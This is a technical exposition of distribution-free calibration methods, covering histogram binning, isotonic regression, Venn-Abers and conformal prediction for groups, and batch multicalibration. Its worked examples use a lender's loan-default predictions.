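The proof also assumes that no two scores are equal. Gupta and Ramdas break ties by adding a random number as small as 10⁻²⁰ to each score. If a model rounds its scores to whole percentages and a bin edge falls on one of those scores, two applicants with that score can then get different predictions. The lender can avoid this by fixing its bins in advance as ranges of whole percentages and using the bound for fixed bins.

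### Weaker guarantees with smaller errors

Per-bin calibration requires every prediction to be nearly right at once. If the lender cares only about a typical new applicant, it can use an average guarantee. A new case falls into only one bin, so the proof doesn't add up failure probabilities over all the bins. This changes log(2B/δ) to log(2/δ) and lowers the lender's error bound from 7.3 to 5.5 points. This version requires the bin averages to be distinct, and another tiny random number ensures that they are.

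Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between prediction and true rate over all cases, so a large error in a small bin has little effect. Gupta and Ramdas illustrate this with a model that predicts 20% for nine cases in ten and 80% for the rest, when the true rates are 30% and 60%. The ECE is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 points, but per-bin calibration holds only for an ε of at least 20 points.

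The ECE of histogram binning is at most √(B/(2n)) on average over calibration sets, or 3.2 points for the lender. The proof bounds the variance of each bin's average, p(1 − p)/m, by replacing p(1 − p) with its maximum, 1/4. If the overall default rate is known to be 6%, the same calculation gives a bound of about 1.1 points.

The main bound is loose when outcomes are rare. An error bound of 7.3 points is of little use in a bin where 6% of borrowers default. Because the labels in a bin are independent draws, the lender can instead compute an exact binomial interval for each bin. If 30 of 499 borrowers in a bin defaulted, the 99% interval runs from about 3.6% to 9.3%, and ten such intervals all contain their bins' true default rates with probability at least 90%. Gupta and Ramdas tried exact intervals in an experiment with 1,000 credit-card customers and found almost no improvement, so the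 gain depends on the data.

### How many bins

Using more bins separates the loans into more levels of risk, but each bin's average is computed from fewer labels. The table shows the effect for the lender's 5,000 loans with δ = 0.1. The last column assumes an overall default rate of 6%.

| Bins | Labels per bin, at least | Error bound for all bins at once | Error bound for a new case, on average | Limit on average ECE |
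|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,999 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 999 | 4.8 points | 3.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 499 | 7.3 points | 5.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 249 | 11.0 points | 7.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 99 | 18.7 points | 12.3 points | 2.4 points |

A single bin has the smallest error, but everyone gets the same prediction. Gupta and Ramdas suggest fixing δ first, usually at 0.1, and then using the curve that relates ε to B to choose a compromise. They call this choice subjective. Their examples are 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, with errors of at most 12, 8 and 6 points. In these examples, the number of bins grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so extra data makes predictions finer and also reduces the error.

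The failure probability δ affects the error much less than the number of bins does. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the lender's error with ten bins from 7.3 to 8.7 points. High precision, however, requires a lot of data. The bound requires about 265,000 loans to bring all ten predictions within 1 point.

*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) recommends tuning the number of bins, for example by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. Tuning uses the labels, so the guarantee above no longer applies without adjustment. A lender that compares 20 values of B on the same loans can restore it by replacing δ with δ/20, which raises the error bound for ten bins from 7.3 to 9.1 points.

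### A test on credit-card defaults

Gupta and Ramdas tested the variants by predicting default in a public data set of 30,000 credit-card customers. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 cases and fitted Platt scaling on another 5,000. They drew a calibration set of up to 10,000 cases and a test set of 5,000 from the remaining 15,000, and repeated this draw 100 times. All methods used ten bins, and the split version used half of the calibration set to place the bin edges.

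With 1,000 calibration cases, about 79% of test cases had a prediction within 5 percentage points of the observed default rate when the method used every case twice, compared with 63% when it split the data. Having fewer labels per bin would cause a difference of about this size. Splitting leaves about 50 labels per bin instead of 100, which makes the averages √2 times as noisy. If the errors are roughly normal, that alone would lower 79% to about 62%.

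In the experiment, 500 cases without splitting, or 1,000 with it, were enough to keep the error to at most 10 points with a failure rate of 10%, on average over cases. The theory requires 1,500 cases without splitting (2,900 for all bins at once) and 17,500 with it.

The 17,500 figure for the split version relies on a constant that has not been proved. The number of cases needed to guarantee well-placed edges is proportional to this constant, which is at least 2,000 in the published proof. Gupta and Ramdas used 100, assuming that a better proof could reduce it that far. With the proved constant, placing the edges alone would take about 166,000 cases. The gap between 1,500 and 17,500 is therefore mostly due to the looseness of the older analysis. In practice, splitting the data roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

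Without splitting, the theory closely predicted the measured results at 3,000 and 7,000 cases but was looser at 1,000. Scaling-binning was nearly the best method at 1,000 cases because it relied on a model and curve fitted to 15,000 other cases instead of estimating ten averages from scratch. By 7,000 cases, averaging the outcomes was better. Equal-width bins and isotonic regression did well on calibration averaged over cases but badly on per-bin calibration, since both tend to produce some bins with few cases and large errors.

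### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes that higher scores should never get lower predictions, which removes the need to choose a number of bins. It sorts the cases by score, starts with each case in its own bin, and merges two neighboring bins whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher average outcome. If four borrowers in order of score have outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1, the middle two merge, and the bin averages give predictions of 0, ½, ½ and 1.

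*Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel, 2026) shows that a method is perfectly calibrated on its own calibration data exactly when it divides the cases into bins and predicts the average outcome in each, as histogram binning does. Isotonic regression and regression trees also do this, with bin edges that depend on the labels. But perfect calibration on the data used for fitting guarantees little, because a method with one bin per case achieves it by repeating the outcomes it was given.

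Gupta and Ramdas's argument doesn't cover isotonic regression, because isotonic regression uses labels to place its bin edges. For some years nobody knew whether it had any useful distribution-free guarantee. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, proved that it does for binary outcomes. They first bound the number of distinct predictions it can make. The average of b binary labels is a fraction with denominator b, and few fractions have small denominators. With 18 cases, the maximum is seven distinct predictions, from bins with averages 0, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾ and 1, which take 1, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 1 cases. In general, the maximum for n cases is about 0.88 × n^(2/3), or roughly 260 for 5,000 loans.

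With many more cases than distinct predictions, a typical bin must contain a fair number of cases. The ECE of isotonic regression therefore shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor, whatever the distribution. At this slow rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many cases, while histogram binning with a fixed number of bins takes four times as many. The constants are also large. If the number of distinct predictions is as high as possible, the explicit bound in the proof falls below 100 percentage points only beyond a billion cases.

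The result therefore answers a question of principle but doesn't give the lender a usable error margin. Rossellini and colleagues think the bound is loose for independent draws, where their simulations suggest that the number of distinct predictions grows only with the cube root of n. Earlier work had shown that the ECE shrinks like n^(−1/3) if the true default rate doesn't oscillate too much as the score changes. Most lenders would accept that assumption, but neither result guarantees calibration in each bin.

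### Numerical outcomes

Histogram binning also works for numerical outcomes with known limits, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded variable. If repayments lie between $0 and $5,000, the bound of 0.073 becomes $364.

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel's approach doesn't need such limits. It extends Venn–Abers prediction, which adds the new case to the calibration data with each possible outcome in turn and records the resulting range of predictions. A numerical outcome has infinitely many possible values, so they first use conformal prediction to restrict these to a plausible set. Their method works with fixed bins or with isotonic regression.

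These intervals can be narrow. Suppose a bin holds 499 loans and the prediction set for the new borrower is $1,280 wide. The new repayment is one of 500 being averaged, so varying it within that set moves the average by at most $2.56. If repayments in the bin have a standard deviation of $400, the average has a standard error of about $18. The narrow interval contains a prediction that is calibrated on average over calibration sets and new cases, but it will often miss the bin's true mean. A lender that calibrates only once still needs the wider margin.

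### Binning against smooth corrections

Binning has stronger guarantees, but smooth corrections often predict better. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Its main measure was the change in Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The best methods for binary outcomes were variants of Platt scaling and a smooth spline curve. In 832 experiments with classical tabular models, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected model, and binning made predictions worse.

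However, the binning methods ranked well on ECE measured with 15 bins. The rankings differ because the Brier score also penalises a correction for discarding information. A bin gives one prediction to borrowers whose risks may differ, while a smooth curve can give them different predictions. In the benchmark, a version of isotonic regression that joins its steps with straight lines did better than the usual one, which supports this explanation.

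Berta and colleagues didn't tune the methods, and a better choice of B might have helped binning. Even so, their results suggest that the default rate usually varies smoothly with the score, as Platt scaling assumes. Binning protects against cases where this assumption fails, but is otherwise somewhat less accurate.

That protection is visible when methods are judged by their worst bin. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (Viti and Holler, 2026) calibrates models that label each pixel of an image as belonging to an object or not. It compares equal-count binning with six other methods, including isotonic regression and temperature scaling, on nine data sets. Binning was the only method that kept the error of every prediction below 10 points with a probability above 90%. It also had more data to work with than the lender has, since even 50 images contain a very large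 number of pixels.

### Data that are not clean independent draws

Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand separate images. Viti and Holler derived a bound that accounts for how strongly each pixel's label affects the others. The bound for independent cases would have given too strong a guarantee on their data. In practice their bound is only approximate, because they estimate the dependence with a second model. It also assumes that, given a pixel's bin, its label does not depend on the bins of other pixels. Lenders can face a milder version of the problem. If 5,000 loans went to 2,500 couples who always default together, the sample carries only as much information as 2,500 independent loans, and the error grows by a factor of about √2.

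The mix of loan applicants can also change. Gupta and colleagues show how to adjust fixed bins if only this mix changes and the risk for a given application stays the same. They weight each past loan by how common such applications are now relative to before, and predict the weighted average outcome in each bin. If the weights lie between L and U, the error bound grows by a factor of (U/L)². When some kinds of applicant become twice as common and others half as common, that factor is 16. The method needs known or well-estimated weights, and it does not help in a recession, when the same application carries a higher risk.

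A lender may also want to keep adding loans until the estimates look precise enough. The usual bounds don't allow this, because the lender might stop at a lucky moment. Gupta and colleagues give a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously. With enough loans, it is only slightly wider than the usual bounds, but with 500 loans in a bin and a default rate of 6%, the error bound is about 16 percentage points instead of 7.

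Labels can also be wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) adapts histogram binning to labels from several unreliable sources, whose error rates it estimates on separate data. Suppose there is only one source, a collection agency that flags 90% of true defaults and wrongly flags 5% of other loans. If the agency flags 13.5% of the loans in a bin, the corrected default rate is (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 10%. Corrected averages can fall below 0 or above 1, in which case the method sets them to 0 or 1, respectively. The method also has a finite-sample guarantee.

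### More than two classes

A model may predict several outcomes, such as full repayment, late repayment and default. The usual extension, described in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025), runs histogram binning separately for each class against all the others and then divides the results by their sum. The division can undo the calibration. If the three bin averages are 75%, 20% and 15%, they add up to 110%, so a calibrated 75% becomes 68%.

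Full calibration is a much stronger requirement. Among cases that receive the same whole list of probabilities, each class must occur with its predicted frequency. The bins must then divide up all possible lists. With ten classes and probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, there are about 26 billion combinations. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, keep only the combinations that can come from rounding down a probability distribution, which leaves at most 184,756. That is still far more bins than most calibration sets could fill.

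The number of cases needed depends on how the error is measured. Bairaktari and Nguyen multiply the gap for each bin and class by the share of cases in the bin. If the total error is the largest of these products, a bin with less than a share ε of the cases cannot push it above ε, so at most 1/ε bins matter. Their algorithm needs about 1/ε² cases, apart from logarithmic factors, and this number grows only logarithmically with the number of classes. It starts from an existing model and keeps its squared error nearly as low as before. But the guarantee is weak for small bins. At ε = 0.05, the predictions in a bin with 4% of the cases could be completely wrong. The algorithm also gives no guarantee for the sum of all the products, which is the ECE.

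In the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, binning each class separately made the tabular models worse, as binning had with two classes. Correcting one class at a time with a smooth curve worked well with only a few classes, but methods that adjust all the probabilities together were clearly better with a hundred or more.

Many users need only the probability of the class that the model ranks highest. Among cases with the same top class, the prediction is either right or wrong, so the bounds for two classes apply. The data must still be divided among all the classes. If 5,000 cases are split evenly among ten top classes and each class gets two bins, there are 20 bins and the error bound is 11 percentage points.

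## Prediction sets for groups that do not overlap

Histogram binning averages the outcomes in each bin. Its conformal counterpart divides the cases into cells and computes a separate threshold in each. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues named it Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases are divided into rectangles. When the cells are demographic groups, researchers often call the goal equalized coverage, a term Yaniv Romano and colleagues introduced in 2020.

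### One threshold per cell

Each case must belong to exactly one cell, and the lender must fix the cells before looking at the calibration data. The lender then runs split conformal prediction in each cell, using only that cell's loans. In a cell with m loans, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest score. This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every cell, on average over calibration sets.

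Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this with the same rank argument as before. Once we know which of the n + 1 cases lie in the cell, every ordering of those cases is still equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the cell's m + 1 scores.

At α = 0.1, each cell needs at least nine cases of its own to have a finite threshold. The table covers cells of that size and larger, assuming independent draws and no tied scores.

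| Cases in the cell | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest score | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 32 | 30th | 90.9% | 4.9 points | 12% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 500 | 451st | 90.0% | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |
| 4,500 | 4,051st | 90.0% | 0.4 points | under 0.1% |

The last two columns come from the Beta distribution. If we replace each score with its percentile in the cell's population, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cell's coverage is the percentile of its threshold. The k-th smallest of m such percentiles follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k.

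With many cells, some will have low coverage by chance. The gap in true coverage between the best and worst of ten cells will average about 4 percentage points with 500 loans per cell, and about 9 with 100. A lender that wants 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage in a particular cell can raise the threshold to the 462nd smallest of 500 scores, or the 96th smallest of 100.

In the lender's example, the single threshold of $640 gave 80% coverage among the self-employed and 91.1% among everyone else. If errors are normal in both groups, separate thresholds that equalize coverage would be about $820 for the self-employed and $620 for the others. The average interval width would hardly change, but the self-employed would get intervals about a third wider than everyone else's.

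The lender also has to know which group each new applicant belongs to. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) note that this can require sensitive attributes. Their alternative learns which cases have similar score distributions and shares calibration data among them, but they prove only that it has marginal coverage.

### Cells that depend on the outcome

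A cell can also depend on the true label. Predicting the set {no default} for every applicant gives 94% coverage overall but 0% coverage among borrowers who default. To prevent this, the lender can compute one threshold from the loans that defaulted and another from those that did not. For a new applicant, it compares the score of each candidate label with that label's threshold.

Of the 5,000 loans, 300 defaulted, so the threshold for "default" is the 271st smallest score among them. If 271 of the 300 had a predicted risk of 4% or more, the lender adds "default" to the set of every applicant with a predicted risk of at least 4%. At least 90% of future defaulters will then have "default" in their sets, but so will many applicants who repay. With fewer than nine defaults in the calibration data, every applicant's set would include "default".

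### Cells based on the prediction

The closest parallel to histogram binning uses the model's own prediction to form the cells. The lender might divide predicted repayments into ten ranges and compute a threshold for each. Coverage is then at least 90% within each range, for example among borrowers with predicted repayments between $3,000 and $3,500.

This works especially well when the size of the errors depends mainly on the predicted value. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2024) explains that coverage at each predicted level can then come close to coverage at each feature value, provided the model is accurate enough. But if errors are larger for the self-employed at every predicted level, these cells do little to help them.

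Separate thresholds also leave the predictions uncorrected, and biased predictions make intervals wider. Suppose errors in one range have a standard deviation of $400. For 90% coverage, the interval must extend about $660 on either side of the prediction if the model is unbiased, and about $820 if it overestimates repayments by $300.

The lender could correct the predictions first. But if it used the same loans to correct the predictions and to set the thresholds, the thresholds would be too low, as they are when set on training data. Venn prediction, which Vovk and others developed for probabilities, avoids this problem by including the new case in the correction.

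### Venn and Venn–Abers prediction

Suppose a new applicant falls into a bin with 499 calibration loans, of which 45 defaulted. The lender calculates the bin's default rate with the applicant included, first as a borrower who repays and then as one who defaults. The two rates are 45/500 = 9.0% and 46/500 = 9.2%, and a Venn predictor reports both. As with numerical outcomes, this narrow range is not a confidence interval for the bin's true default rate.

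Of these two numbers, the one that uses the applicant's true outcome is perfectly calibrated. With that outcome included, the bin holds 500 exchangeable loans, and the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is a default is exactly the share of defaults in the bin. This is the conformal rank argument applied to an average instead of a rank.

Venn–Abers prediction replaces the fixed bins with isotonic regression. Suppose four borrowers, in order of score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1, and a new applicant's score lies between the second and the third. If the applicant repays, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and isotonic regression merges the middle three into a bin with average ⅓. If the applicant defaults, that bin's average is ⅔. The Venn–Abers prediction is the interval from ⅓ to ⅔. The proof still holds because isotonic regression treats all five cases alike and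 predicts the average outcome in each of its bins.

The lender doesn't know which end of the interval is calibrated, since that depends on the outcome. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* explains that the choice of bins doesn't affect the guarantee, but affects the width of the interval and how informative the predictions are. With one bin per case, the two predictions are 0 and 1, one of which is always right, while with a single bin for all 5,000 loans, both are about 6%.

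When a decision requires a single number, van der Laan and Alaa take the midpoint of the interval and move it towards the overall average by a fraction equal to the interval's width divided by the range of possible outcomes. If the interval runs from 20% to 30% and the overall default rate is 6%, the midpoint of 25% moves a tenth of the way to 6%, giving 23.1%. The adjustment is larger for wide intervals because they indicate that isotonic regression is overfitting.

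### Self-calibrating conformal prediction

Van der Laan and Alaa combine Venn–Abers prediction with conformal thresholds, so that the lender gets a corrected repayment forecast and an interval around it. For each candidate repayment y, the method has four steps:

1. Add the new borrower to the calibration set with repayment y, and correct all the predictions by isotonic regression.
2. Compute every borrower's absolute error around the corrected prediction.
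3. Take the 90% quantile of the errors among borrowers with the same corrected prediction as the new one, including the new borrower.
4. Admit y to the prediction set if the new borrower's error is at or below that quantile.

When y is the true repayment, the new borrower is exchangeable with the others who share the corrected prediction, so coverage is at least 90% at each corrected prediction. If no two errors are equal, coverage exceeds 90% on average by at most the expected number of distinct corrected predictions divided by n + 1. With 5,000 loans and 17 distinct predictions (about the cube root of 5,000), this bound is about 0.3 percentage points.

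The corrected prediction in this guarantee depends on the unknown outcome, as in Venn–Abers prediction. With a large calibration set, the corrected predictions for different possible outcomes are usually close together, so the uncertainty matters little. The method takes more computation than ordinary thresholds, but van der Laan and Alaa processed data sets of 5,000 to 40,000 cases in minutes by using a grid of 200 predictions and 200 outcomes.

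They tested self-calibrating prediction on a survey of 15,656 people, predicting the logarithm of how much medical care each person used. In one version, they trained the model on the raw amounts and took logarithms afterwards, which made it overestimate. Self-calibrating prediction removed this bias and gave narrower intervals than the alternatives, including one that set a separate threshold in each bin. But the other methods kept the biased predictions, and an ordinary recalibration beforehand might have achieved much of the same gain.

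The experiment required at least 20 people at each corrected prediction. With 20 people, the standard deviation of coverage is about 6 percentage points, so the coverage a user gets at that prediction from their one calibration set can be far from the guaranteed level.

### Thin cells in survey data

Rafe and Das tested separate thresholds for the 12 race and education groups in their survey, each with 32 to 355 calibration respondents. For their strongest model, the average gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups within each split rose from 13.5 points to 14.7, and the average prediction set grew from 3.24 labels to 3.28. They conclude that separate calibration does not reliably make coverage fairer.

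The method does better in the averages over 100 splits, which are more reliable. Separate thresholds narrowed the range of average coverage across groups from 86.7–92.3% to 89.7–93.5%. They raised average coverage to 92.5% for Black college graduates, previously the worst-covered group. These results roughly match the theorem, which guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets.

With test groups this small, a gap of roughly 10 points would appear within a split even if every group had exactly 90% coverage. The smallest gap for any model and method in the study was 10.5 points. Still, a user with one small calibration set faces chance variation in the thresholds.

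Rafe and Das also misstate the coverage in thin cells. They give a "floor" of 93.0% for 32 cases, but this is 1 − α + 1/(m + 1), the upper bound. The exact average is 30/33, or 90.9%, if scores don't tie. In the largest cell, with 355 cases, it is 321/356, or 90.2%. Rounding therefore gives the smallest cell only 0.7 points more coverage than the largest. The cells differ much more in how reliable their coverage is, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points in the smallest and 1.6 in the largest.

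A compromise is to move each cell's threshold towards the overall one. Rafe and Das give a cell's own threshold a weight of m/(m + 50), where m is the number of cases in the cell, so the weight is 39% for 32 cases and 88% for 355. Average coverage then ranged from 89.5% to 92.9%, and the gap within a split was 13.3 points, barely smaller than with a single threshold. The method has no finite-sample guarantee, but it avoids some of the instability of separate thresholds. Black college graduates' sets grew by 0.16 labels instead of 0.44.

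### Risk control and the limits of small cells

Coverage treats every miss alike, although a repayment $10 outside the interval matters less than one $2,000 outside. Conformal risk control limits an average loss instead. The loss must have a known maximum and must never increase when the prediction set grows. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, apply it cell by cell. In each cell, they choose the smallest threshold at which

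(sum of the cell's losses + largest possible loss) / (m + 1) ≤ allowed average loss.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, this is the usual conformal rule. For 100 cases and an allowed average loss of 0.1, the losses can sum to at most 9.1, so the rule allows nine misses and sets the threshold at the 91st smallest score.

The rule has a usable threshold only if m + 1 is at least the largest possible loss divided by the allowed average loss, so larger losses require larger cells. Suppose the loss is the number of dollars by which a repayment falls outside its interval, up to a maximum of $5,000. If the lender allows an average loss of $50, m + 1 must be at least 100, so each cell needs at least 99 loans.

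Aldirawi and Guo prove that the same minimum applies to any deterministic method that uses only the cell's own data and has to work for every exchangeable distribution. Suppose a cell has eight calibration loans, the allowed miss rate is 10%, and one of the nine loans, including the new one, has an enormous error. The chance that it is the new one is 1/9, or about 11%. Then the calibration loans look perfect, so a method that responds with a finite threshold can miss more than 10% of the time. Methods can avoid the minimum by pooling data across cells or making assumptions about how similar the cells are.

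Even above the minimum size, a group's average coverage can change only in fixed steps. With 32 cases and no ties, each step is 1/33, so average coverage jumps from 87.9% to 90.9%, and no deterministic rule that ignores the order of the cases can guarantee exactly 90%.

### When groups overlap

Crossing the lender's two overlapping groups, the self-employed and borrowers under 30, gives four cells, the smallest with 100 loans. Coverage of 90% in each cell implies 90% in both original groups, because each group consists of whole cells. But crossing k groups can produce 2^k cells. Eight groups can produce 256 cells with an average of about 20 loans each, and many may have fewer than nine.

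Barber and colleagues avoid crossing groups by computing one threshold for each original group and giving each borrower the largest threshold among their groups. This is valid because raising a threshold can only add outcomes to the prediction set, so no group's coverage falls below what its own threshold provides. They include the whole population as a group and leave out groups with too few calibration cases. They also raise each threshold very slightly to allow for the chance of leaving out a group that is large enough in the population.

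The largest-threshold rule gives too much coverage. Suppose that self-employment is the only characteristic that affects the size of the errors. A tenth of all borrowers and a tenth of borrowers under 30 are self-employed, so both groups have a threshold of $640. The self-employed have a threshold of $820. Under the rule, self-employed borrowers get $820 and everyone else gets $640, although $620 would be enough for them. Coverage is then about 91% both overall and among borrowers under 30.

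The excess can be larger when borrowers belong to many small groups, because the largest of several noisy thresholds tends to be too high. If four groups have the same true threshold and each estimate comes from 100 separate loans, the largest estimate gives about 93% coverage on average.

Aldirawi and Guo reduce the excess by using separate data to fit an adjustment to the score for each group, which makes the thresholds more alike. If the lender subtracts $200 from the errors of self-employed borrowers, each group's threshold becomes about $620, so taking the largest no longer adds much excess. The guarantee holds even if the adjustment is badly wrong, though the intervals may then be wider than necessary.

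For losses other than a simple miss, equal thresholds may not be enough. If groups depend on the true outcome, the combined set includes outcomes admitted for other groups, and some of these may be close to the true one and reduce the loss. In one three-outcome model with an allowed average loss of 0.10 and a maximum of 2, at least one group's average loss is 0.06 or less. Calibrating the loss of the combined set avoids this waste, but it uses a single threshold for all groups, which can also make the sets larger. In Aldirawi and Guo's experiments, neither approach was always better.

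## Calibrating probabilities in overlapping groups: batch multicalibration

When groups overlap, a lender that builds prediction sets can avoid undercovering any group by giving each borrower the largest threshold among their groups. Taking the largest value does not work for probabilities, because overstating the risk of default is as much a calibration error as understating it. Calibrating separately for each combination of groups soon leaves too few cases in each one. Batch multicalibration instead corrects a single predictor repeatedly, each time for one group and one predicted value.

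### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, defined two requirements for a list of groups. Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average within every group G, up to an error ε:

|E[Y − f(X) | X ∈ G]| ≤ ε.

Multicalibration requires them to be calibrated within every group, at each predicted value v:

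|E[Y | f(X) = v, X ∈ G] − v| ≤ ε.

Multicalibration exempts up to a fraction ε of each group, because nobody can check calibration at a predicted value that only a few members receive. A group's average error is a weighted average of its errors at each predicted value, so multicalibration within ε implies multiaccuracy within 2ε.

The reverse is not true. The table divides the lender's 5,000 loans by predicted risk and by whether the borrower is self-employed. Suppose for now that the loans match the population exactly.

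| Predicted risk | Self-employed borrowers | Defaults among them | Other borrowers | Defaults among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 300 | 9 (3.0%) | 3,700 | 151 (4.1%) |
| 10% | 150 | 11 (7.3%) | 650 | 69 (10.6%) |
| 30% | 50 | 22 (44.0%) | 150 | 38 (25.3%) |
| All | 500 | 42 (8.4%) | 4,500 | 258 (5.7%) |

The predictions for the self-employed add up to 12 + 15 + 15 = 42 defaults, the number that occurred. The predictions for the other borrowers add up to 258, which is also right, so the model is multiaccurate for both groups. It is also calibrated overall, since 60 of the 200 borrowers with a predicted risk of 30% defaulted. But it is not multicalibrated, because self-employed borrowers with a predicted risk of 30% default at a rate of 44%. This error cancels out in the group's total because the model overestimates the risk of the other self-employed borrowers.

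A model can be calibrated for a group without being calibrated for its subgroups. If the model gave every self-employed borrower a risk of 8.4%, it would be calibrated for the self-employed but unfair to the safest of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore want the list of groups to include every group that a simple computation on the features can pick out, such as every group defined by the values of four attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 groups of that kind.

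The list of groups has to be limited, however. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that an imperfect model is nearly always miscalibrated on some group, such as the cases it gets wrong. Calibrating it on that group could require a perfect predictor.

Multicalibration also differs from equal error rates, another common fairness requirement. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are calibrated in both cities, but sunny days had an 80% forecast of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second. Equalising the forecasts for sunny days across the cities would make them less accurate. Multicalibration preserves the accurate forecasts,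 but it does not correct outcomes that reflect past discrimination.

### The patching algorithm

"Batch" means that the lender makes all its corrections with one fixed sample of labelled cases, then uses the corrected model without seeing further labels. In the online version, each outcome arrives soon after its prediction, and the forecaster can keep adjusting.

The algorithm looks for the worst combination of a group and a predicted value, which we can call a cell, and corrects it with a patch:

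1. Round every prediction to a grid, for example to multiples of half a percentage point.
2. In every cell, compute the share of all cases that it contains and the gap between the average outcome and the predicted value.
3. Find the cell with the largest product, share × gap².
4. If that product is at most η, stop. Otherwise, add the gap to the predictions in that cell, round them to the grid, and return to step 2.

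Suppose the lender's list contains three groups: the self-employed, borrowers under 30, and everyone. The lender sets η = 0.00003. The worst cell contains the 50 self-employed borrowers with a predicted risk of 30%, of whom 22 defaulted. The gap is 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.14 and the share is 50/5,000 = 0.01, so the share times the squared gap is 0.01 × 0.0196 = 0.000196. The first patch raises these 50 predictions to 44%.

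This patch makes the 30% prediction wrong for the group containing everyone. Before the patch, that prediction was right for borrowers overall. The patch changed it for the 50 self-employed borrowers, and only 38 of the remaining 150, or 25.3%, defaulted. The algorithm has to correct the prediction for those 150 too.

Patches can also partly undo one another. Suppose that ten of the 50 self-employed borrowers are under 30 and three of the ten defaulted. The first patch moved their predictions to 44%, 14 points too high for borrowers under 30 with that prediction, so the third patch moves them back to 30%.

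| Patch | Group | Old prediction | New prediction | Borrowers | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-employed | 30% | 44% | 50 | 0.000196 |
| 2 | Everyone | 30% | 25.5% | 150 | 0.000065 |
| 3 | Under 30 | 44% | 30% | 10 | 0.000039 |

If the other predictions for borrowers under 30 are accurate, every product is now below η and the algorithm stops. A cell with a share s of the cases can still have a gap of up to √(η/s). This limit is 1.7 percentage points for a cell with a tenth of the loans, 5.5 points for one with a hundredth and 17 points for one with a thousandth.

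These small remaining gaps can add up. The model now predicts 47.6 defaults among the self-employed instead of the correct 42, because it still overestimates the risk of those at 4% and 10%. The patches removed a large error in one cell but left the group's average prediction 1.1 percentage points too high. A lender that also cares about group averages can check whole groups as well as cells, or choose a smaller η.

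The finished model is the original one plus a list of patches. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes storing this list and applying the patches to new cases one at a time. For example, the score of a self-employed applicant aged 25 goes from 30% to 44% and then back to 30%, while the score of an employee aged 45 goes from 30% to 25.5%. The order matters because if the second patch came first, it would move both scores to 25.5% and neither of the other patches would apply.

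### Why the process ends

Each patch lowers the model's squared error, E[(Y − f(X))²], by exactly share × gap² before rounding. If the gap in a cell is Δ, the squared error within that cell falls by

E[(Y − f)² − (Y − f − Δ)²] = 2Δ × E[Y − f] − Δ² = 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ²,

where the expectations are over the cell. Predictions elsewhere don't change, so the overall squared error falls by Δ² times the cell's share. In the lender's first patch, the squared error among the 50 borrowers falls from 0.266 to 0.2464, a drop of 0.0196. Among all 5,000 it falls by a hundredth of that.

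The algorithm patches a cell only if this product exceeds η. Squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so there are at most 1/η rounds. A patch may create a new gap in another group, but it still reduces the squared error over all cases, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier set of predictions.

Rounding slightly raises the limit on the number of rounds. It moves a patched prediction by at most half a grid step, or 0.0025 for the lender, which adds at most 0.0025² to the squared error. That is about a fifth of η, so each round still achieves most of its reduction in squared error. The lender's model starts with a squared error of 0.0535, which limits the algorithm to about 2,250 rounds, though the example took three. Without rounding, the patches could create more and more predicted values, each with fewer cases.

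*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter stopping rule. Its algorithm adds up the products at all predicted values within each group and continues until every total is at most a tolerance τ. With about 1/τ grid values, a total above τ guarantees only that at least one product is above roughly τ², so the limit is 4/τ² rounds.

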